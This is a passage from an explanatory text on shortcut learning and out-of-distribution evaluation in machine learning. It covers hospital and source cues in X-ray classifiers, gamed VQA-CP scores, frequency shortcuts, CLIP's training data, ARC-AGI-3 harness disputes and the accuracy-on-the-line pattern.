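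A classifier can score higher on the combined test set than on either half because the AUC compares pairs of images. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without it. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH 0.91 × 0.80, or about 73%, of the time. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right using no information about the lungs. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the program gets half of them right by chance. It gets the remaining 2% wrong. Its AUC is 0.73 + 0.13, or about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on the test images.

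The same method accounts for the score of 0.931. Suppose the combined classifier always ranks Mount Sinai above the NIH, and within each hospital is only as good as its separate scores suggest. Pairs within Mount Sinai make up 18.4% of the total and pairs within the NIH 6.8%, so the expected AUC is

0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 ≈ 0.929.

Telling the hospitals apart is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the apparent improvement. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images, similar to the 99% that Dack and Dai found for four other collections. But knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai, who only has to compare Mount Sinai patients with each other.

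This shows that the hospital shortcut is enough to produce the score, but not that networks learn it. To test whether they do, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. In one version the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in others it was around ten times higher at one hospital than at the other. With unequal rates, the AUC rose on new patients from the same two hospitals and fell on patients from Indiana. Because only the link between hospital and disease had changed, this is better evidence of a shortcut than any comparison between existing datasets.

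The Indiana results in the table are less conclusive. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined classifier runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That classifier's estimate of 0.815 is still the highest of the three, so training on both hospitals may have produced the best classifier for Indiana as well as the most misleading test score. People labeled the Indiana images, while two different text-reading programs labeled those from the other hospitals, which could account for part of any difference.

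### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers on data in which all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one collection and all those without it came from another. The source therefore predicted the disease perfectly, whereas the hospital predicted it only imperfectly in the Mount Sinai and NIH data.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that others had collected from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negatives were the NIH's 112,120 images, all from one hospital. Networks trained on this mixture did well on held-out images from the same mixture but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

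The researchers then tested whether something other than a shortcut could explain the drop in performance. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to learn shortcuts, had an equally large drop. Figures in scientific papers probably show unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish patients were labelled by laboratory tests and could include some with normal-looking lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

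Maps of influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows that authors had drawn on their figures, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. To test the letters' effect, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker in the style of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so editing damage does not explain the result.

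Collecting positive and negative images from one region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish data alone, where the negatives came from one hospital and the positives came from several hospitals in the same area at a different time. These networks also did well on held-out images and poorly on images from the other dataset.

Even a good score at a new hospital would not have shown that the networks relied on signs of the disease. If men are more likely than women to test positive at both hospitals, a network that recognises the patient's sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new one. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came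 from signs of the disease. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the networks used the markers, because nobody measured how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that carry over.

Datasets curated by medical professionals can avoid some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. COVIDx, assembled by computer scientists, had both differences, while the other three, curated by medical professionals, had neither. Only these two cues were tested, so a dataset without them could still contain left and right markers that reveal the label.

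### Vision-language models

The classifiers described so far each learned one task from one dataset, which researchers could search for suspicious patterns. Nobody can search the training data of a large vision-language model in the same way, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious correlations by working backwards from the models' mistakes.

GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then flagged 1,717 of these errors that might have come from a misleading cue, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them. In a typical case, a model might say that the weather is rainy because someone in a sunny scene is holding an umbrella.

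For each of these questions, an image generator produced ten new pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept the question if at least one of three models scored 30 points lower with the feature present. The 124 remaining questions and their misleading pictures form the SpuriVerse benchmark. The table shows some of the 15 models they tested.

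| Model | Original questions | New pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored above 37.9% on the original questions, which is below chance. This is partly because every question was drawn from GPT-4o's errors, so GPT-4o was bound to score badly, as would any model that tends to make the same mistakes. The 124 questions are also only 0.2% of the source benchmarks, so a model could fail all of them with hardly any effect on its score on the full benchmarks.

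Comparing pictures with and without the misleading feature is a better test of cause, but ten pictures of each kind is a small sample. If a model's true accuracy were 60% on both kinds, chance would produce a drop of at least 30 points about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a drop about a third of the time. Some of the 124 questions may therefore have passed by chance. Others do not obviously involve a correlation, such as those where a model mistakes a mannequin for a person.

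These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better on the same questions. But results from 2026 suggest that larger-scale pretraining does not remove the general problem. Lotfinia and colleagues' results with swapped X-rays are one example. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) also reports that large pretrained audio models still rely on background sounds when they learn a new class from a few recordings.

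A prompt that told GPT-4o to describe misleading features before answering raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%, while asking it only to reason step by step raised it to 25.0%. Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on the generated pictures for most of the 124 correlations and tested them on correlations they had held out.

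| Training pictures | Qwen-2.5-7B, held-out correlations | Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, held-out correlations | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Misleading pictures | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Misleading and ordinary pictures | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore misleading cues in general and use the whole scene. They think the models did worse on ordinary questions because they had previously relied on shortcuts, which usually give the right answer.

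The results could also mean that the model learned to reject the answer suggested by the most prominent cue, whatever the picture shows. That answer is wrong in every misleading picture, and the rule would work on the held-out correlations too, because Yang and colleagues selected them in the same way. It would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The generated pictures without the misleading feature could help to separate the two explanations, since a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should do well on those too.

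## How out-of-distribution tests are built, and how they are gamed

Two things could explain why Yang and colleagues' models scored higher after fine-tuning. Most OOD tests leave some similar doubt, because researchers cannot observe the ability they care about and have to infer it from scores on data they chose.

### What a pass rules out

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish a dataset from the ability its builders want to measure. ImageNet is meant to measure object recognition, but reproducing its labels doesn't demonstrate that ability, since a lookup table could do the same. Object recognition can't be measured directly, so researchers use accuracy under a chosen distribution shift as a proxy.

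An out-of-distribution test separates rules that score the same on the i.i.d. test. In the stars and moons example, the location rule and the shape rule score the same until the shapes can appear anywhere. A model that relied on location would then have about a one-in-a-million chance of classifying 20 images in a row correctly. Twenty of these images are therefore enough to reject the location rule, which more i.i.d. images could never do.

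The same 20 images provide no evidence against the pixel-counting rule, because that rule does not depend on location. An OOD test rules out only the shortcuts that its shift breaks, so a model can pass by relying on any that still work.

A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Accuracy can fall because a shortcut the model relied on no longer works, or because the new images are blurrier, oddly edited or simply harder. To control for such effects, Xiao and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from images of the same class.

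Geirhos and colleagues also propose that, by default, researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its score equally well. They adapted this rule from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan gave to students of animal behaviour in 1903. It is a good rule, but it depends on someone having thought of the shortcut, so a model can still look competent because nobody has tested the cue it uses.

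### Ways of building a shift

The easiest way to build an OOD test is to split an existing dataset differently. VQA-CP does this to break the link between a question's first words and its answer. The photographs, the crowd workers and their phrasing stay the same, so shortcuts based on any of those still work.

Holding out a whole source of data breaks more correlations at once, although the test's designers don't choose which ones. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten datasets of this kind in *WILDS*. In one, the model has to detect tumours in microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. After standard training on images from three of the hospitals, accuracy was 93.2% on new images from those three and 70.3% on images from the hospital reserved for the test. The second figure is more relevant to a new hospital considering the model. It is less useful for explaining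 the model's errors, because the hospitals differ in staining, equipment and patients at once, and the test can't reveal whether the model relies on a cue that all five share.

Test builders can also control the shift while they collect the data. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked crowd workers to photograph household objects at home, and randomly assigned the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. A frying pan could therefore appear on a bed instead of in the kitchen. The accuracy of image classifiers dropped by 40% to 45% compared with ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the dataset because its controls let researchers separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint. The controls also make the photographs rather strange, and some of the drop presumably comes from views that would make people hesitate too.

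Another method makes minimal changes to existing test examples. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits that usually changed the right answer, such as turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one with a few new words. They did this for ten datasets, and models did worse on the edited examples, by up to 25%. Because nearly everything else stays the same, a model that gives the same answer to both versions has probably missed what the edit changed. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes such edits as a causal test, since they show what a model answers when someone intervenes on the question or image, which ordinary test data cannot show.

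Contrast sets include only the changes their editors think to make. They are also slow to write, so they tend to be small.

The last kind of test makes two cues point to different answers, as in the images with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. If a network calls such an image an elephant, researchers learn that it followed the skin rather than the outline, whereas a wrong answer on an ordinary OOD test shows only that something failed. The crossed trials in the robot experiments also revealed which cue was being followed.

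### How hard should the test be?

According to Geirhos and colleagues, a good OOD test has a clear distribution shift and a well-defined intended solution, and is too hard for most current models. The shift need not be visible to people, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest checking for it by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, as in the dataset-naming game. This check seems too easy to pass. Liu and He's network could tell apart almost any large image collections, so a successful classifier shows that a shift exists, but not that it matters for the task. Requiring a well-defined intended solution excludes tests with no right answer, such as asking a classifier of natural photographs to label white noise.

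The third condition, unlike the others, concerns how researchers should spend their time. A test that every model passes still shows that the models don't rely on the shortcuts it breaks, but it leaves little to improve, so Geirhos and colleagues would rather put limited resources into harder cases. They expect tests to need replacing as models change. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, was meant to avoid the shortcuts that an open-ended conversation allows. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked more closely and found more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen.

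Tal Linzen made a broader case against i.i.d. leaderboards in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020). Language researchers at the time usually pretrained a model on any amount of text, fine-tuned it on a task's training set, and tested it on examples from the same distribution. Linzen argued that this favours models that can absorb huge amounts of text and fit the fine statistical details of one dataset, whether or not those details hold elsewhere. People learn a language from several orders of magnitude less text and generalise more consistently. He wanted evaluations that reward learning as quickly and robustly as people do, to supplement or replace the existing leaderboards.

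Bowman and Dahl (2021) accepted that the leaderboards were broken but rejected the popular fix of adversarial and OOD test sets. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* argues that these test sets guarantee low scores for current models while obscuring the abilities that a benchmark should measure. Mislabelling a fifth of a test set would also lower every model's score, without making the test better. Collecting only examples that some existing model gets wrong can fill a test with oddities and labelling errors, and it ties the test to that model's weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl ask instead for tasks that properly cover the ability, reliable labels, enough examples to detect small improvements, and some penalty for systems with harmful social biases.

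Their criticism is strongest against tests that choose examples only because models fail on them. These include ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that several strong classifiers consistently get wrong, and the benchmarks that Asadi and colleagues filtered with the same models they wanted to compare. The criticism applies less to HANS, where grammar determines the labels and the test follows from a stated guess about which rule the model uses. But HANS covers only three rules, so it is a poor measure of language inference as a whole. A targeted OOD set seems best suited to checking for a particular shortcut, and it becomes unreliable when researchers use it to rank systems.

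### How VQA-CP became a target

Researchers designed VQA-CP to check for one shortcut, but by 2020 they were ranking systems by it, and it had become the standard OOD benchmark for visual question answering. VQA-CP is a clear case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Scores had risen steadily, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* identified three common practices behind the increase.

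The first was to exploit the fact that, for each question type, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set. Almost all published methods relied on this knowledge, by design or inadvertently. Some used a question's opening words directly, and one used the same question-type annotations that the dataset's makers had used to create the split. Many of these methods would fail or need considerable changes if the bias lay elsewhere, such as in the images.

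The second practice was choosing models by their test scores. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so researchers used scores on the OOD test itself to tune settings and decide when to stop training. Some admitted the problem but saw no alternative, because data held out from training would not have the shift. This does more damage than it would on an i.i.d. benchmark, where the settings that suit the training data also suit the test data. On VQA-CP, the settings that suit each are very different, so a search over settings can lead to inverted answers even if nobody intended it.

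The third practice hid the effects of the other two. To show that a method still worked on ordinary questions, researchers retrained it on VQA v2 and tested it there, so they evaluated a different model from the one with the good OOD score. Because VQA v2 is balanced, a method that inverts the training frequencies has little to invert there and appears harmless.

To find out how much these practices could raise scores, the researchers wrote a program that ignores the image. It matches the opening words of a question to one of 65 types and counts how often each answer occurs with that type in the training data. It then picks an answer at random, with probability inversely proportional to its count. If 90% of the training answers for a type are "yes" and 10% are "no", the program outputs "no" 90% of the time. Very rare answers would get very large weights, so the researchers discarded answers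 below a frequency threshold, which left 1, 2 and 3 as the only numbers the program could output.

They also took an ordinary network and, at test time, deleted its favourite answer to every question, so that it gave its second choice. Another version was closer to published methods. It paired each question with a random picture from another question and penalised the network for giving the correct answer a high probability in that case. With λ as the weight of the penalty, the training loss was

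L = L_ordinary + λ · P(correct answer | question, random picture).

The penalty, which looks like a reasonable way to stop a network from answering without evidence, is smallest when the probability of the correct answer is 0, not 50%. On a yes/no question, lowering the probability of "yes" raises the probability of "no". If most training answers to a type of question are "yes", the network learns to favour "no", the more common answer in the test, whenever the picture doesn't help.

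The table gives accuracy in percent. The second column uses 8,000 questions that the researchers held out at random from the VQA-CP training set, so it measures the same model on the training distribution.

| Method | Held-out training data, all | OOD test, all | OOD yes/no | OOD number | OOD other | Retrained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA | | 31.30 | 57.99 | 13.68 | 22.14 | 48.24 |
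| Learned-Mixin+H, a published method | | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | 56.35 |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |
| Ordinary network | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 59.93 |
| Ordinary network, top answer deleted | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 31.84 |
| Ordinary network, random-picture penalty (λ = 12) | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 57.24 |

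The random program beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions, where the best had scored 72.78%, and on number questions, where the best had scored 31.12%. It got almost none of the remaining questions right, but its overall OOD score was still slightly higher than that of GVQA, the model introduced with the VQA-CP dataset. On held-out training data, it scored 24.35%, about 40 points below an ordinary network.

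The random-picture penalty is more troubling because its results would have looked respectable in a paper. It raised the overall OOD score by 16.5 points, enough to beat the published methods. Nearly all of that gain came from yes/no and number questions, while accuracy on the other questions rose by a quarter of a point. On held-out training data, the same model lost 10.5 points. The usual check, retraining on VQA v2, would have shown a loss of only 2.7 points, which most readers would accept in exchange for robustness.

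A method can lose accuracy on the training distribution without gaming the test. A model that stopped using priors would lose accuracy there, just as a network that ignores colour scores lower on ordinary Colored MNIST. The size of the drop and where it occurs are better evidence. The network with its top answer deleted got 44.12% of held-out yes/no questions right, which is worse than a coin flip, and a model that had only stopped using priors would not score below chance.

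Calling every method that targets question priors a cheat also seems too harsh, since VQA-CP exists to penalise models that rely on those priors. A method that removes one known bias is useful wherever that bias occurs. The mistake was to present the gain as better generalisation in vision and language, when the benchmark could show only that the method reduced this one bias.

### Repairing the benchmark

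The researchers still considered VQA-CP useful, but recommended reporting results for the same trained model, with the same settings, on both the OOD test set and a random sample held out from the VQA-CP training set. This replaces retraining on VQA v2 and removes only 8,000 questions from the training set.

They also advise analysing only the questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. These questions have more than a thousand candidate answers, so inverted guessing gets almost none of them right. The overall score is easy to game, because a small classifier can identify the type of answer needed for over 99% of questions. A developer could use it to send yes/no and number questions to the random program, and tune a real model on the difficult ones.

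When a method improves the score, its developers should find out why. If the improvement comes from a penalty, a stronger penalty should have a stronger effect. Developers should also tune baselines as much as the new method, and report small gains as averages over several random seeds, because many papers reported differences no larger than the variation between training runs.

For future benchmarks, the paper proposes several splits of the same data, from an ordinary random split to an extreme shift, each breaking a different kind of correlation. A method that inverts answer frequencies could do well on one split but would do poorly on another, and reporting a score for each split would reveal this. Using several splits is probably the paper's most valuable suggestion, since knowing exactly how any one split was built would help developers less. Model selection remains a problem, because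 developers still need shifted data for tuning, and data they tune on no longer represent an unknown shift. OOD splits can also leak information about the test set in ways that random splits do not. For example, some VQA-CP methods used extra annotations of where people look in an image, and these happened to cover a subset of training questions whose answers were distributed more like the test set's.

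### Shortcuts that survive the shift

A model could score well on VQA-CP by using a rule designed for that benchmark's particular distribution shift. A model can also pass an out-of-distribution test with the same shortcut it learned in training, if the spurious feature still predicts the label after the shift.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) studied *frequency shortcuts* in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad gradients to fine stripes. A network that can recognise a class from a small subset of these frequencies may have little need for the rest of the image. Most such subsets correspond to textures.

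The search divides the spectrum into large patches, tries many random selections of 60% of the patches, and keeps those from which the network classifies best. It then repeats this within the surviving selections, using smaller patches. After six rounds, 0.6⁶ or about 5% of the frequencies remain. A class counts as having a shortcut if the network still recognises more than a chosen share of its images from these frequencies alone. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary pictures of window screens but 94% of the pictures reduced to a few frequencies, so the other frequencies had been lowering its accuracy.

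Wang and colleagues then compared classes with and without such shortcuts across several test sets, using two ResNets and two networks with transformer layers. The networks did better on the shortcut classes in ImageNet-v2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. The same was true in ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions to test images, and under small adversarial changes to the pixels. These three tests all leave much of an object's texture in place. The advantage disappeared on hand-drawn sketches, and the networks did worse on the shortcut classes than on the rest in ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions. One network, for example, recognised a dugong after a change of contrast but not in a sketch.

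Wang and colleagues conclude that current OOD benchmarks can overstate how well a network generalises, because they don't account for whether its shortcuts are still present in the test images. Their comparison between classes is not a controlled experiment, since classes with a distinctive texture may be easier in photographs and harder in drawings for reasons unrelated to the network's shortcuts. The evidence that the networks can classify from these frequencies alone is stronger, because the researchers tested this directly by removing everything else from the images.

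One of their results suggests that a shortcut may not always be a defect. CCT, a network that combines convolutions with a transformer, relied on frequency shortcuts for more classes than any other network tested. It was about as accurate as a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (80.6% against 80.1%) but scored higher on the corrupted images (57.7% against 48.9%). CCT also seemed to use other features alongside the shortcuts, and the two networks differ in much more than their shortcuts, so this does not show that the shortcuts caused the better score. It is still a good reason to ask which shift an "OOD score" refers to, because a texture rule works well enough for recognising a dugong in fog but poorly for recognising a drawing of one.

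### When nobody knows the training data

A test is out of distribution only relative to a training distribution. Anyone can check what ImageNet contains, and sketches are clearly unusual in it, so they are out of distribution for a network trained on it. Developers train current large models on much of the web and rarely disclose the details. The web contains many sketches, cartoons, blurred snapshots and heavily compressed images, along with many of the benchmarks themselves.

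CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and did far better than earlier networks on the out-of-distribution test sets that accompany ImageNet. Either it had learned to recognise objects more robustly, or its training data included pictures much like the test pictures.

Two studies tried to separate these explanations by retraining CLIP on parts of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed the training images that most resembled the test images, until the remaining data were no closer to the OOD tests than ImageNet is. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies of test images were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

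The second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), included some of the same researchers and removed more images from the training data. It sorted web images by style and trained CLIP models only on natural photographs, excluding drawings and other renditions. The models lost much of their accuracy on renditions, and the researchers describe the robustness of web-scale models as largely an illusion. The two results are compatible, since a model seems to benefit a great deal from having seen sketches but may not need near-copies of the test sketches.

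Whether this counts against CLIP depends on what CLIP is claimed to do. Training on sketches is the obvious way to get a program that labels sketches. But the model's OOD accuracy on sketches is then no longer evidence that it is robust to shifts absent from its training data.

One response is to design shifts that the web is unlikely to contain. Fanfei Li, Thomas Klein and colleagues (2025) did this in *LAION-C*, a successor to ImageNet-C. They argue that most of the older corruptions, such as blur and JPEG artefacts, are common in web images, so high scores on them could reflect exposure during training. Their benchmark uses six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller ones. These were difficult for many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini models of the time, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Exposure to common corruptions therefore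 can't fully explain the progress of image models. LAION-C can also go out of date as its predecessor did, because its distortions are public and anyone can add them to a training set.

### Private games and the dispute over harnesses

The other response is to write new tasks and keep them secret. ARC Prize, a non-profit, does this with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are abstract puzzles meant to need little prior knowledge. Its stated principle is that the test taker must not know what the test will be. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in 2025 when they documented new models.

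ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with small turn-based games. A player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes how the score at launch depended on efficiency. For each level, it was

(human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

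A model that took 100 actions to finish a level that a capable first-time human player finished in 10 would therefore earn 1% for that level, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. People solved all 135 games, while the leading models scored below 1%. Six months later, one model had nearly solved the benchmark under one set of test conditions.

| Model | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
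| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch | Official | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, public games | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember between them. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness had limited GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's version kept it and summarised older parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. The resulting 38.3% is nearly five times the official 7.8%, although OpenAI's title claims only a tripling,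 and the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied by ruling out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers, provided the report states them and their cost.

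In an earlier experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handwritten harness and scored 97.1% on a game its writers knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Like knowledge of the split in VQA-CP, the harness raised the score only on the test its writers had in mind.

ARC Prize now reports two results for a model. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter, even with no reasoning, and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness. So by the time of Astra, much of what the Standard harness measured was probably how well a model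 manages with poor memory, which is a real ability but not the main one that made the games interesting.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and admits that the outlet had made the same comparison itself. The benchmark supports comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The 99.9% is the better estimate of what a customer with access to those features could get from the model on such games.

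Secrecy protects the test only partly. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the games to the company's servers, so it calls this set "semi-private". It requires agreements that the companies retain no data, acknowledges that some leakage is possible, and plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year. ARC Prize also watches the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. People can train on the public tasks, so if the semi-private score catches up, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This check is harder to interpret in ARC-AGI-3 because the public games are more difficult than the semi-private ones, which could hide an advantage from training on them.

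Even perfect secrecy would guarantee only that a model had not seen the particular games in the private set. The same organisation designs the public and private games, with the same format and the same ideas about what makes a puzzle fair, so the private games would be close to an i.i.d. test for a model trained on thousands of imitations of the public ones. No published evidence shows that such training explains Astra's score, and ARC Prize found that the model wrote compact, accurate descriptions of each game's rules as it played, which looks more like learning the game than recalling it. ARC Prize still declined to call the result artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and are much simpler than the real world.

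## When i.i.d. scores predict out-of-distribution scores

Good OOD tests are hard to build, and developers can game them. They would also be largely unnecessary for ranking models if the i.i.d. score gave the same ranking. In many experiments it does, and this is the strongest evidence in favour of the random split.

### A second ImageNet test set

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-v2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Slight differences from that procedure lowered the accuracy of existing models substantially, but models that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of 219 ImageNet models on the new test set against their accuracy on the old one. With both axes rescaled, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation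 in accuracy on the new test set.

Replications like this one are evidence that reusing test sets has done little harm, but they are less informative about shortcuts. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure, so any regularity it produces, such as grass around cows, should also be in the new set. Consistent with this, the networks in Wang and colleagues' frequency experiments did better on ImageNet-v2 in the classes for which they had a shortcut.

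### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks. They tested each on held-out data from its training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many shifts, the points fell close to a line, a pattern now known as *accuracy on the line*.

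The line is straight only on a *probit* scale. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2 for 97.7%, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The relation is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(i.i.d. accuracy) + b.

With the invented values a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, it gives these predictions:

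| i.i.d. accuracy | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted OOD accuracy | 67.6% | 80.3% | 88.1% | 96.4% |

Raising the i.i.d. test score from 95% to 99% adds about eight points on the shifted data, twice the i.i.d. gain. If models follow this line, a developer who works only on the i.i.d. score also closes most of the gap between the two scores.

The next table shows how well such lines fitted. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

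| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, ImageNet pictures with the same ten labels | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects (YCB) | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
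| Camera-trap pictures, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap pictures, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation or training time moved it along the line but not off it, as did training on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. The pattern also extends beyond copies of academic benchmarks, since the satellite and camera-trap datasets come from real applications. The fit is weakest for camera-trap models trained from scratch, where the background is an obvious possible shortcut.

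Under some shifts, i.i.d. and out-of-distribution accuracy had no linear relationship. On Camelyon17, the dataset of tumour images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the i.i.d. test scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from the new hospital. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Heavy data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it but did not eliminate it.

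Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the pictures did, R² rose to 0.93.

### Distance above the line

A training method can raise OOD accuracy simply by raising i.i.d. accuracy. To separate this from a gain in robustness, researchers measure *effective robustness*, a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its i.i.d. score. On the invented line above, a model with 90% on the i.i.d. test and 84% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of 3.7 points. A second model with 95% and 88.1% has an effective robustness of zero, although it scores higher on both tests.

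Few methods raised out-of-distribution accuracy much beyond what i.i.d. accuracy predicts. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training, data augmentation and several other interventions did no better than ERM on ImageNet-v2, ObjectNet and the satellite images. Pretraining on other data sometimes helped. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on both the i.i.d. and out-of-distribution tests, but on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images they stayed on the same line as networks without pretraining. On the camera-trap pictures they followed a different line. The researchers conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with cameras in new positions, whereas the satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

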